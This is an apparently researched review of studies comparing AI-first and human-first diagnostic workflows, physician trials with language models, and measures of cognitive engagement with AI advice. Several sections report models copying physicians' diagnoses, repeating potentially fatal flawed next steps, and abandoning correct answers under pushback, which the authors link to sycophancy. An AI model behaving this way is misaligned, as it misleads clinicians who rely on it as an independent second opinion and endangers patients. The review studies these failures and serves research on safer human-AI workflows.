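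The AI was usually right, so disagreement with it was a useful warning of a possible mistake, and the AI-first group seems to have used that warning more. The evidence is weak because the margins of error are wide and some radiologists never asked for a second opinion. The two groups also gave similar likelihood estimates, so neither was clearly more confident overall.

Order made little difference for critical findings, which is reassuring about anchoring on the AI. The AI-first group reported 67% of the critical findings with a triangle, and the human-first group reported 65%. For less serious findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The radiologists may have looked harder for themselves when a mistake would have been dangerous, but the researchers did this analysis only after seeing the main results.

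Fogliato and colleagues suggest keeping the AI-first workflow and adding extra steps only for certain disagreements, though they did not test this. For example, a radiologist who overrules a high-confidence AI result on a critical finding might have to write down a reason or get a second radiologist's opinion.

Answering first doesn't always reduce agreement with AI. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* found that physicians agreed more with a language-model system when they made their own diagnosis first. But the group that diagnosed first consisted of five specialists, while the other group had three specialists and three residents (doctors still training in a specialty), so seniority could explain the difference.

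### Knee scans and ECGs

The strongest results in favour of AI-first come from two experiments with simulated AI advice, reported in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023). The formulas for displacement and the other workflows also use data from this paper.

In the knee study, 12 radiologists each read 240 MRI scans, half AI-first and half human-first. The AI was right on 80% of the scans. For half of the scans in each order, a heat map also showed which parts of the image had mattered most to the AI's answer.

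In the ECG study, 44 residents and specialists each read 20 ECGs, and the AI was right on 70% of them. The researchers randomly assigned 23 people to AI-first and 21 to human-first, and the two groups had equivalent expertise. After giving a diagnosis with the AI's advice, everyone saw a written explanation and could revise their diagnosis.

In the 2025 reanalysis by Cabitza and colleagues, AI-first did better than human-first on both the knee scans (84% versus 77%) and the ECGs (82% versus 66%). The 2023 paper also found a statistically significant advantage for AI-first in both studies, but its more detailed results show that the advantage was uneven.

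| Accuracy | No AI | Human-first | AI-first | Human-first, with explanation | AI-first, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI, less expert | 77% | 84% | 81% | 73% | 83% |
| Knee MRI, more expert | 81% | 85% | 85% | 80% | 86% |
| ECG, less expert | 45% | 63% | 83% | 67% | 82% |
| ECG, more expert | 66% | 68% | 82% | 69% | 82% |

With the knee scans, AI-first did better only when there was a heat map. The 12 radiologists' average accuracy without a heat map was about 85% human-first and 84% AI-first. With a heat map, it was 78% human-first and 85% AI-first. In the ECG study, AI-first did much better with or without an explanation.

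The papers also differ on the number of radiologists in the knee study, with 12 in the 2023 paper and 14 in the 2025 paper. The 2023 table gives an average accuracy of about 81% for the human-first workflow, compared with 77% in the reanalysis. Two more radiologists could lower the average that much only if they were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing between "normal" and "abnormal". On the 2023 figures, the AI-first workflow leads by about 3 percentage points on knee scans instead of 7.

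### Why AI-first readers scored higher

Cabitza and colleagues had not expected AI-first to work better. They suggest that people who have recorded an answer tend to stick to it even when the AI correctly contradicts them. They also suggest that early advice may replace the reader's own gut feeling, leaving the reader free to examine the case more deliberately. The first idea is easier to check, while the second remains a conjecture because neither study measured how people reasoned.

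If sticking to one's own answer explains the AI-first lead, the lead should be largest where people stuck to their answers most. In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini analysed the human-first data from both studies. When the AI disagreed, the knee radiologists kept their own answer 87% of the time and the ECG readers 68%. When the reader was wrong and the AI was right, the knee radiologists kept the wrong answer roughly five or six times as often as they corrected it, while the ECG readers did each about equally often.

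The advantage of the AI-first workflow should therefore have been larger for the knee scans, but it was much larger for the ECGs. The knee radiologists clearly rejected a lot of good advice, but there is no comparable figure for the AI-first workflow because it records no provisional judgements.

Cabitza and colleagues pooled six datasets from more than 300 medical professionals. They found that people kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements with the AI, and that rejecting right advice was a bigger problem than accepting wrong advice. Here too, everyone gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and the balance could be different when the AI's answer comes first.

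Another possible explanation is that early advice mainly helps less experienced readers, who have less knowledge to fall back on. If so, they should gain more than experts from seeing the AI's advice first. The ECG results fit this only loosely. Without explanations, less expert readers were 20 points more accurate when they saw the advice first than when they judged first, but experts were also 14 points more accurate. In the knee scan study, the less expert radiologists, of whom there were only four, did 3 points worse with the advice first when there was no heat map and 10 points better when there was one. Inexperience may add to the effect, but it can't explain why the cardiology experts gained so much.

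The groups, or the cases they read, may also have differed. This matters most for the ECGs, because the AI-first group never read any without advice, so their accuracy without it is unknown.

Given the human-first group's results, 82% seems surprisingly high. Per 100 ECGs, these readers got about 54 right on their own and the AI got 70 right, a total of 124 correct answers. They disagreed on 39 ECGs, and at most one of them could be right on each, so at least 85 of the correct answers came from ECGs where they agreed. Each of those ECGs counts as two correct answers, so both were right on about 43. Adding the 39 disagreements gives at most 82 ECGs on which either the reader or the AI was right.

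The AI-first group's accuracy was also 82%. If these readers were no more skilled than the human-first readers, they must have chosen correctly between their own view and the AI's almost every time, while the human-first group did so in about 58% of disagreements. Early advice could in principle help in another way, for example if a wrong suggestion prompts a reader to think of the right diagnosis, but that effect would have to be large to explain the result.

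Chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference between randomly assigned groups. Missing answers are a more serious worry, because the paper reports 1,352 responses, but 44 people answering every question would have given 2,180 diagnoses. The AI was always right on the first five ECGs, so anyone who stopped early saw better advice than the 70% figure implies. If more people in the AI-first group stopped early, that group's average would be too high.

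In the knee study, the same radiologists worked in both orders, but the scans may have differed between the orders. Cabitza and colleagues describe the human-first data as covering 120 scans, which suggests that every radiologist read the same 120 scans in that order. If those scans were harder, the human-first order would look worse than it is.

The drop with heat maps could have a similar cause, since only 60 scans had both a heat map and the human-first order. The radiologists changed only about one answer in 20 after seeing the advice, so the maps could hardly have produced a 7-point gap on their own. But the maps did make radiologists more likely to give up a right answer for wrong advice, so they may have caused part of the drop.

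The published data can't separate these explanations. A better experiment would first measure every reader's unaided accuracy, then have half the readers see one set of cases AI-first and the other set human-first, with the sets swapped for the remaining readers. Until someone does this, the ECG result is reasonable evidence that early advice can help, but not that it helps by 16 points.

Despite their results, Cabitza and colleagues recommend using the human-first workflow when a hospital introduces AI, and again at regular intervals. The provisional judgements doctors make before seeing the advice would show whether they are losing skill and whether the advice improves their decisions. In the two studies, just under half of the changes people made after seeing the advice were for the worse.

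### Similar past cases instead of an answer

In *Never tell me the odds*, Cabitza, Natali and colleagues kept the human-first order but left out the AI's diagnosis. They asked 16 orthopaedists (ten specialists and six residents) to look for fractures in 18 X-rays of the spine. After each first answer, the system showed three similar X-rays from past patients with known diagnoses, two that matched the doctor's answer and one that contradicted it. The doctor then gave a final diagnosis.

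Doctors in the study rarely changed an answer they had already recorded. They changed 16 of 288 answers, correcting 11 of their 61 mistakes and making 5 new ones. Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, but the increase was not statistically significant. The study had no AI-first group, so it can't compare the two orders.

The choice of past cases may have contributed to this. A doctor who had wrongly answered "no fracture" saw two similar spines without a fracture and only one with a fracture. The format was meant to make people think again, but it gave them more evidence for their first answer than against it. When their confidence changed, it rose about twice as often as it fell.

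Six of the ten specialists became more accurate, but none of the residents did. The residents had been more accurate to begin with (83% against 76%), so they had fewer mistakes to correct. But they rated the past cases as more useful than the specialists did.

An explicit diagnosis from the AI can lead more doctors to change their answers. *Calibrating Reliance* includes another study of spinal X-rays, in which seven orthopaedic specialists received the AI's answer after giving their own. They adopted it in 44% of disagreements, and their accuracy rose by about 9 points. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they changed their answer more often than they kept it. The study used only 12 X-rays, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but these doctors were clearly more willing to change their first answers than the knee radiologists were. Recording an answer first seems to make people much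 less willing to change it in some tasks than in others.

### Where readers look

Eye tracking provides some evidence of whether readers who see the AI's answer first examine the image or just accept that answer, which accuracy alone can't show. In the pilot study *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025), radiologists read chest X-rays with AI boxes marking suspected lesions from the start. The boxes affected how soon readers looked at a lesion, how long they looked at it and how much of the lungs they viewed. The researchers summarise the pattern as "find fast, verify thoroughly".

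If larger studies confirm this, showing AI advice early does not necessarily make readers careless about the areas it marks. Readers who follow the boxes may still miss lesions outside them, because they may search the rest of the image less carefully. The radiologists in the pilot also differed in how much they relied on the boxes, so some may have checked very little, which an average would not show.

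*Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025) included reports that an AI had filled in before the reader saw the chest X-ray. Residents and medical students read the same 35 X-rays three times, first writing freely, then completing a structured form, and finally correcting the AI's version of that form. The AI alone was more accurate than the readers who used it. Everyone used the three formats in the same order, so the effect of the AI is hard to separate from growing familiarity with the images. The researchers did not compare early with late advice, but they list this as a question for later work.

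The value of the human-first workflow depends on whether people look at the image again after seeing the AI's answer, so eye tracking would be particularly useful there. In their study of dog X-rays, Fogliato and colleagues found that human-first radiologists often moved on soon after revealing the AI's estimates, which suggests that they often don't look for long.

### How the studies differ from practice

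All these studies had few readers, and some had few cases. For the studies in the 2025 reanalysis, Cabitza and colleagues contacted the heads of hospital units or schools, who recruited members of their research groups, students or colleagues. Such volunteers may be more interested in AI than most doctors. Cabitza and colleagues place their evidence at level 5 of a ten-level scale for studies of medical AI.

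The researchers also chose difficult cases. Fogliato and colleagues included more of the X-rays that radiologists had disagreed on, and a cardiologist picked complex ECGs. Hard cases produce more disagreements between the reader and the AI, which makes differences between workflows easier to detect. In routine work, where most cases are easier, the order of advice would probably affect fewer decisions.

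No patient's treatment depended on the answers. The veterinary radiologists also had only one image per dog and no medical history, where they would normally have several images and some notes. A radiologist with more information might rely less on the AI in either workflow.

The simulated AIs were wrong on 20% of the knee scans and 30% of the ECGs, so readers saw mistakes regularly and had good reason to stay alert. With a more accurate system, a reader might see hundreds of correct answers in a row and gradually stop checking. A single experiment can't capture that change, so it may make AI-first look safer than it would be after a year of use.

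## Trials of physicians diagnosing with language models

When doctors ask a large language model for a diagnosis, their own diagnosis can influence its advice if it appears in the text the model receives. The image studies didn't have this complication, because an AI that reads ECGs gives the same output whatever the doctor thinks. With a language model, the order of the steps can change what the AI recommends as well as how the doctor responds to it.

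### The AI's opinion first or second

In a 2024 trial, Goh, Gallo and colleagues asked 50 physicians to work through written cases using either their usual resources alone or those resources plus a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

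*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same cases and scoring to test whether a more structured way of working would help. The 70 US physicians in the trial were 39 residents and 31 attendings (fully trained physicians), nearly all in internal medicine. Each had an hour for up to six cases drawn from real patients. For each case, they named three possible diagnoses, listed findings for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps, such as tests.

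The AI was GPT-4 with a long set of instructions and no extra training. It offered five possible diagnoses and seven next steps. The 27 physicians in the AI-first group pasted the case into the system at the start and had its analysis while they worked. The 43 in the human-first group first answered using their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference sites. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its opinion, and kept or revised their answers.

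The system could also combine the two opinions in a table that listed each diagnosis, who had proposed it, and the evidence for and against it. It then invited the physician to discuss the case.

Two physicians graded each answer out of 19 points without knowing which group it came from. Fifteen points were for the three possible diagnoses and the evidence, and four were for the final diagnosis and next steps. A physician who got the final diagnosis completely wrong but earned every other point would have scored 89%, so the scores don't measure the share of patients diagnosed correctly.

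| | Usual resources | Human-first | AI-first | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 75% | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Average time per case | – | 688 seconds | 631 seconds | – |

Physicians did significantly better with the AI in either order than with their usual resources. After adjustment, the AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher than the human-first group, but the difference was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The researchers had planned the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. The difference in time was not significant either.

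The AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the four points for the final diagnosis and next steps, a significant difference of about a third of a point per case (*p* = 0.026). These decisions would affect a patient most directly. However, this was a secondary outcome, and the test treated every case as independent even though each physician contributed about four. Answers from one physician tend to resemble each other, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

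The advice sometimes made the human-first group's answers worse. On the same four points, the score rose after the advice in 52 cases and fell in 12. Most of the falls were of one point.

### Why the two groups are hard to compare

Everett and colleagues randomised whole online sessions of up to five physicians, so everyone in a session used the same order. The 27 AI-first physicians may have come from as few as six sessions. Colleagues who sign up for the same time slot may have similar training, and 56% of the AI-first group worked at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, compared with 35% of the human-first group. The main analysis accounted for differences between physicians but not between sessions, so its confidence interval is probably too narrow.

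The groups differed in more than the order. In the human-first workflow, the synthesis was supposed to appear automatically, but the system failed to produce it in 10% of cases. AI-first physicians could choose whether to see it. Six physicians, all in the human-first group, didn't always follow the instructions, and some pasted in the case without their own answers. A third of the human-first group never continued the conversation after the required steps, compared with 11% of the AI-first group.

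The 75% for usual resources has a different weakness. No separate group worked without AI, so the figure is the human-first group's score before it saw the advice. People who know that advice is coming may put less work into their first answers, and a second look at a case can raise the score even without advice.

In a later trial on kidney disease, the measured gain from AI advice depended on the baseline. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) included a human-first group, which answered before seeing suggestions from GPT-5, and a control group that had no AI. After seeing the suggestions, the human-first group had the right diagnosis among its top three in 57.5% of cases. That was 32 percentage points above its own first answers (25.4%) but only 20 points above the control group (37.2%).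 The human-first group may have started below the control group because it made less effort at first, or because it was less skilled by chance, since it had more trainees and less experience.

The 75% baseline in the trial by Everett and colleagues looks sounder, because physicians without AI in the 2024 trial scored 74% on the same cases. But the AI-first group never worked without AI, so its 10-point gain still depends on the assumption that the two groups were equally skilled.

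The paper also gives two scores for the AI alone, 90% (a median of 89.5%, rounded up) and 87% (apparently the average). The physicians' scores are averages, so 87% is the fairer comparison. It comes from only 30 answers, five for each case. The graders counted only the first three of the seven next steps the AI suggested, although nobody had told it to list the best ones first, so its score might be slightly too low.

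Finally, the researchers didn't plant any wrong advice, so the trial can't show which order protects physicians better when the AI is wrong. With an AI this accurate, a physician could do well by following it almost every time, and the AI-first group may have scored higher for that reason alone. The AI did make a few mistakes on its own. In one case, it stated that a patient had a fever when the recorded temperature was 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), and it corrected itself only after the physician objected.

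Everett and colleagues credit the improvement over the 2024 trial to their customised system, since the model alone did about equally well in both. That is possible, but they had no group using ordinary ChatGPT for comparison. A facilitator also showed everyone how to paste the whole case into the system, which might have helped with ordinary ChatGPT too. Only 8% of these physicians had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The 2025 preprint concluded that customising the model can meaningfully improve accuracy. The published version keeps that conclusion but calls the trial exploratory and says its results suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them.

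### A second opinion that copies the first

The human-first workflow was meant to combine two independent opinions. The model's instructions were to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers, but the researchers noticed in the transcripts that the model didn't seem to do this.

To check, the researchers took 29 AI opinions from each group, covering the same two cases. The AI-first opinions served as a comparison because the model had written them without seeing any physician's answers. The researchers counted how often the AI's list included everything the human-first physicians had written.

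| AI's opinion included all of the physician's | Model had not seen the physician's answers | Model had seen them |
|---|---|---|
| Possible diagnoses | 3% (1 of 29) | 48% (14 of 29) |
| Next steps | 24% (7 of 29) | 52% (15 of 29) |

The sample is small and the researchers decided on this analysis after the trial, but the difference for diagnoses is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The physician's answers were in the same message as the case, so they could affect the language model's output even if it was told to ignore them. Everett and colleagues connect the copying to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which can arise when developers train them on human ratings that favour agreeable answers.

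An invented example shows why this defeats the purpose of a second opinion. Suppose a doctor is right in 70 of 100 cases and an AI is right in 85, each case has two possible diagnoses, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 64 cases, and the shared answer is right in 93% of them. In about 25 of the 30 cases where the doctor is wrong, the AI's answer differs from hers.

Now suppose that the AI sees her diagnosis first and repeats it in 40% of cases. They agree on 78 cases, but the shared answer is right in only 81% of them. The AI contradicts her in only 15 of the 30 cases where she is wrong. She gets more reassurance and fewer warnings, and she can't tell which agreements are copies. Making people commit first is supposed to help because disagreement prompts further thought, and copying removes much of that disagreement.

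It also affects the comparison between the two orders. Physicians in the human-first group received advice that partly repeated their own answers, while the AI-first group received independent advice. Some of the AI-first group's advantage may therefore come from better advice rather than from how physicians think. Everett and colleagues didn't grade the AI's opinions in the human-first group, so the size of this effect is unknown. The effect can't explain the results with image AI, which never received the readers' answers.

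Software can keep the physician's view from influencing the model's first opinion by sending the model only the case. It can store that opinion and show it once the physician has recorded an answer, so that both judge the case independently. A second request can then give the model both opinions and ask for a synthesis. The model's original opinion should stay on the screen, because the synthesis could again favour the physician's view.

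Bentegeac and colleagues came close to this design. Their physicians answered first and then saw a "frozen" suggestion that their answers could not affect. But the trial had no AI-first group, so it can't show which order works better when the advice is independent.

### How far a doctor's input can steer a model

Many of the same researchers then studied the copying on a much larger scale in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026). They tested eight models in 21 versions that differed mainly in how much the model reasoned before answering. They used 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and ran each one 20 times under three conditions. The model saw the case alone, with an expert's diagnoses and next steps, or with a flawed opinion that left out the right diagnosis and recommended steps an inexperienced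 doctor might suggest. The researchers again instructed the model to think independently.

They also ran GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4, on the cases with and without some of the physicians' answers from the trial. Its list shared at least three diagnoses with the physician's in 8% of runs without those answers and 79% of runs with them. For next steps, the overlap rose from 13% to 75%. This is much stronger evidence of copying than the original 58 opinions.

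When the models were given the expert's opinion, they included the right diagnosis more often, by an average of 20 percentage points. But the right diagnosis was already on the expert's list, so the models could simply repeat it, which would add little for a doctor who had already thought of it.

The flawed opinion is the more important test, because doctors who have missed the diagnosis most need a second opinion. In the trial data, 25 of the 92 physician answers that Lopez and colleagues examined lacked both the right diagnosis and the steps needed to reach it. On the journal's cases, the share of model answers that included the right diagnosis fell by an average of 5 points when the models were given the flawed opinion. GPT-4o lost 30 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost none. GPT-5 lost 10 points without extra reasoning, and between 2 and 4 in versions that reasoned more before answering.

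The models also repeated dangerous advice. Clinicians rated how much each flawed next step could harm a patient. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least once in 20 runs, and the average for all the models was 32%. When the researchers kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of a model's runs, the average fell to 5%. The same filter kept 73% of the expert's helpful steps. A hospital could use this method but would have to run the model many times for each patient.

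Another remedy was to add a statement that the clinician wasn't confident. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, this recovered the accuracy lost to the flawed opinion and kept the benefit of the expert one. It did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps. It also offers little protection if doctors have to add the statement themselves, since a doctor who is confidently wrong won't think to do so.

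A model that gives its opinion first can still change it in the discussion afterwards. Lopez and colleagues had each model choose a final diagnosis and then presented a clinician's argument against it. When GPT-4o was wrong and the clinician argued for the right diagnosis, it changed its answer every time. But it also changed its answer 97% of the time when it was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis. Since the two rates are so close, persuading such a model gives a doctor almost no evidence that she is right.

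The versions of GPT-5 that reasoned more had the opposite problem. They gave up a right answer only 6% to 7% of the time, but accepted a valid correction only about 27% of the time. Lopez and colleagues recommend that physicians ask models that are easily swayed for a diagnosis before sharing their own, and treat models that rarely change their answers as a separate second opinion, without arguing with them.

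These experiments used scripted clinicians, so they show how doctors change a model's advice but not what doctors would do with the changed advice. The scripts were also short and tidy, unlike many real messages.

### Reminding physicians who is responsible

A workflow can also influence how carefully a physician resolves a disagreement with the model. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) tested whether telling physicians who is accountable for the decision helps. The analysis covered 96 physicians in China, each of whom diagnosed ten cases adapted from the national licensing exam. They diagnosed each case before seeing GPT-5.2's advice and reasons, and could revise a diagnosis only if the AI disagreed with it.

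One group read that the physician had full responsibility, and another read that the physician and the AI's developers shared it equally. A third, "dynamic" group saw a reminder about accountability when the physician and the AI disagreed. A control group received no such information.

| | Control | Full | Equal | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 59% | 60% | 50% | 72% |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy (points) | 15 | 19 | 38 | 4 |

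The dynamic group did significantly better than the others on both measures and beat the control group by a little more than one case in ten. Telling physicians that they had full responsibility made no clear difference. The equal group was significantly more overconfident than the control group. It was also less accurate, though that difference was just short of statistical significance. Liu and Wu suggest that shared responsibility made people less careful, but they didn't measure how responsible anyone felt.

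The result fits the idea of adding friction only where it is likely to help, since the reminder interrupted physicians only when there was a disagreement. But it is hard to explain why the equal and dynamic groups finished 22 points apart when they started out about equally accurate and revised their answers about equally often. The dynamic group must have made much better revisions. Liu and Wu don't report GPT-5.2's own accuracy on the ten cases, so it isn't clear whether the equal group followed bad advice or made poor use of good advice.

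The trial was also small, with 24 physicians in each group, and participants could see which responsibility rule applied to them. The researchers registered their plan before collecting data but entered the study in a clinical trial registry only afterwards. For that reason, the journal advises readers to assess the study's claims carefully. The finding needs to be replicated before a hospital relies on it, preferably over a longer period, because physicians may start to ignore a reminder they see every day.

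### Physicians with a model, and the model alone

In all three trials that also scored the model alone, it scored higher than the physicians using it, though the difference was not significant in the trial by Everett and colleagues.

| Trial | Model | Physicians without it | Physicians with it | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine, 2024 (median scores) | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
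| General medicine, 2026 (average scores) | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% |
| Kidney disease, 2026 (right diagnosis in top three) | GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% |

In the kidney trial, much of the potential benefit was lost because physicians often did not adopt correct advice. In 178 cases, the physician's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. Physicians corrected their answers in 85 of these cases and left the other 93 wrong. Human-first workflows risk this kind of under-reliance, but the trial had no AI-first group, so it is unknown how much of it came from answering before seeing the advice.

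Bentegeac and colleagues also report that wrong advice led physicians to change only 1 of 69 initially correct answers to a wrong one. The 69 appear to be nearly all the correct first answers, including those where GPT-5 agreed, so the figure doesn't show how often physicians resisted wrong advice when they received it.

Reviews that combine many studies are less definite. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers ten peer-reviewed studies, found by a search up to June 2025. In the studies that also tested the model alone, physicians working with it did not consistently do better than the model alone. Physicians working with the model scored 4.9 points higher on diagnosis and treatment decisions than people working without AI, but this estimate came from only two studies, and a new study's result would probably fall between 32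 points worse and 41 points better. The review found no overall saving in time.

Research on other kinds of AI has found similar results. Medical Economics describes a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Working together improved the results when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person led to worse results than the AI achieved alone. In a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, teams of physicians and AI did not do better than the AI alone.

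This doesn't mean hospitals should let a model diagnose patients by itself. In the written cases, someone had already done much of a doctor's work by examining the patient, choosing the tests and leaving out most of what was irrelevant. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) identified 4,609 studies of language models in clinical medicine, but only 1,048 used data from real patients, and 19 of those were randomised trials. Bentegeac and colleagues add that, in the same review, the models outperformed people in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often when the tasks were realistic and the clinicians experienced.

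The models in these trials are also old for October 2026. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and the physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues used a customised version of it in December 2024 and January 2025. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and GPT-5.2 later that year. Newer models could strengthen the case for either order. If they make fewer mistakes, physicians lose more by rejecting their advice, which favours AI-first. If they are less prone to copying, as some of the newer models in the study by Lopez and colleagues were, physicians who answer first will get a more useful second opinion than GPT-4 gave them.

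## Whether people think more, and why they may not

Designers ask people to answer first or make them wait in the hope that they will think harder, but most of the experiments measured only the answers people gave. People may follow wrong advice less often because they examine it, or because they give all advice a little less weight, as the radiologists who read X-rays of dogs seem to have done. More detailed studies suggest that answering first doesn't reliably get people to engage with the advice, and that people often skip checks that seem to take more effort than they are worth.

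### Signs of thinking

Nobody can observe thinking directly, so researchers rely on signs of it, and each can mislead.

| Measure | Sign of more thought | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Longer decisions | People may be waiting, distracted or struggling with the interface |
| Changes of mind | Correcting a first answer after seeing advice | People can switch without thinking, or think hard and keep their answer |
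| Questions to the AI | More questions, or more searching ones | Asking can take the place of thinking |
| Thinking aloud | Weighing evidence, doubting oneself or the system | Quick intuitions leave little to report, and talking may change how people reason |
| Later performance without AI | Better answers on similar cases | People can think carefully about a case without learning anything they can reuse |
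| Self-report | Higher ratings of effort | The effort may have gone into a clumsy workflow, and people use rating scales differently |

For example, the people who opened more ChatGPT prompts after first trying two puzzles alone may have been more curious about the solution, or just more eager to be told the answer.

In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) compared several measures on the same work. They had 40 experienced developers build small web applications with any AI tools they liked, half within one hour and half within four. The researchers assumed that people short of time would rely on AI more, so a good measure should differ between the two groups. Self-reported mental load was almost identical in both. Time spent with the tool, number of uses and the share of code it wrote did not differ significantly either.

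The paper's own measure did differ between the groups. A recording of keystrokes and screenshots is divided into steps, and a language model estimates how many steps an average person would have needed without AI. If a job took 60 steps with AI and would have taken 100 without it, the offloading score is 0.4. The average score was 0.45 with the short deadline and 0.31 with the long one. But the score only counts the steps people handed over, which may have needed very different amounts of thought. It also depends on the model's guess at how many steps the job would have taken without AI.

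People can hand work to an AI and still understand the result. Padmakumar and colleagues asked each developer ten questions about the finished program. Developers with higher offloading scores tended to know slightly less, but about 30% of participants had moderate or high offloading scores and still answered well. Several of them said they had used the AI for features they didn't know how to build. Excluding this group made the link between offloading and poor understanding much stronger, but the researchers decided to exclude it only after seeing the results.

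### Physicians thinking aloud

Asking people to talk while they work gives a closer view of their reasoning. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?* (Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues, 2021), an early study of this kind, followed 68 novice and 12 experienced physicians as they diagnosed cases with an AI system that gave both right and wrong advice. The researchers identified five patterns of decision-making from what the physicians said aloud and from interviews and questionnaires.

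Good decisions often differed from bad ones in metacognition, which is how people monitor and control their own thinking. Jussupow and colleagues distinguish monitoring one's own reasoning from monitoring the system. In the spinal X-ray example, a doctor monitors herself when she notices that she said "no fracture" after checking only half the image, and monitors the system when she asks whether it might have mistaken an old injury for a new one. Many wrong diagnoses resulted from failures in one or both. Some physicians relied on their beliefs instead of the data, and others searched for information too superficially.

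A human-first workflow gives the doctor an answer to compare with the AI's, but she still has to ask these questions herself. It may even discourage her from asking them when the AI agrees with her. According to the theory that Jussupow and colleagues draw on, people start with an intuitive view, keep it as long as the evidence seems to confirm it, and look for less information when they feel confident. So if the AI repeats the doctor's mistake, she may stop looking sooner than she would have alone.

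The study was designed to build a model of how physicians reason with AI advice, so it doesn't show which workflow produces the most monitoring. Thinking aloud could also make people more careful than usual, because they have to justify themselves to a listener.

### Learning as a test of engagement

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) used learning as a sign of engagement that people can't easily fake. They reasoned that someone who engages with an explanation should learn from it, while someone who only takes the recommendation should not.

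Participants chose which of two meals had more fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, such as avocados being high in fat. Every fact appeared in three different questions. The first tested what the participant already knew, the second came with the AI's help, and the third tested what the participant had learned, again without help. Each way of giving help had its own experiment.

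| What people saw | Participants | Better choices with help? | Learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation from the start | 251 | Yes | No |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 268 | Yes | No |
| Explanation without a recommendation | 221, then 300 in a repeat | Yes | Yes |

The researchers were surprised that people who answered first didn't learn. They think a recommendation, whether it comes early or late, lets people act without working through the explanation. Without a recommendation, people have to use the explanation to reach an answer.

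The result for answering first is especially puzzling because the human-first group received nearly the same information, in the same order, as a comparison group that got feedback. People in the comparison group answered without AI, then learned whether they were right and read the same kind of explanation. Earlier research with this quiz had found that people learn from such feedback. But the feedback was definite, while the AI was introduced as "right most of the time but not always". The human-first group could also still change their answer, so they may have concentrated on whether to switch and paid little attention to why.

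People may have thought carefully about a meal and forgotten the fact by the next question, so a lack of learning doesn't prove a lack of thought. The AI was also right every time, so the experiments couldn't test whether people who learned more would have caught more mistakes. The later house-price experiment by Le and colleagues partly fills that gap. Giving people evidence without a recommendation reduced over-reliance, but the researchers didn't measure learning.

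### Cognitive surrender

In their preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, which proposes a "System 3", Shaw and Nave (2026) studied what happens when nothing in the workflow slows people down. They call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender", and distinguish it from cognitive offloading, where someone deliberately hands part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but keeps reasoning about it.

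Participants in the three experiments answered seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, each with a tempting wrong answer. Most had a chatbot beside the puzzle and could use or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong one on others, always with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, 238 people had access to the chatbot and 121 did not. Those with access opened it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. The table shows the share of correct answers in the first and third experiments, including puzzles on which people did not open the chatbot.

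| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Experiment 3, control | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Experiment 3, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The chatbot in the first experiment was wrong about half the time, yet people who had it got about 51% of the puzzles right on average, compared with 46% for people without it. The gains from right answers were larger than the losses from wrong ones. But people's confidence rose from 65% to 77%, much more than their accuracy, and did not fall significantly among those who were given more wrong answers.

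Shaw and Nave count it as surrender when someone consults the chatbot and gives its wrong answer. Across the three experiments, this happened in 73% of the cases where people consulted a chatbot that was wrong. However, people often fall for the tempting answer without help, and the control group in the first experiment got 54% of the puzzles wrong. If the people who opened the chatbot were about equally good at the puzzles, wrong advice raised their error rate from about 54% to about 80%, so it caused only about a third of their errors. Some of them may also have thought about the explanation and found it convincing. The experiments show that the chatbot influenced people, but they can't show how much each person thought.

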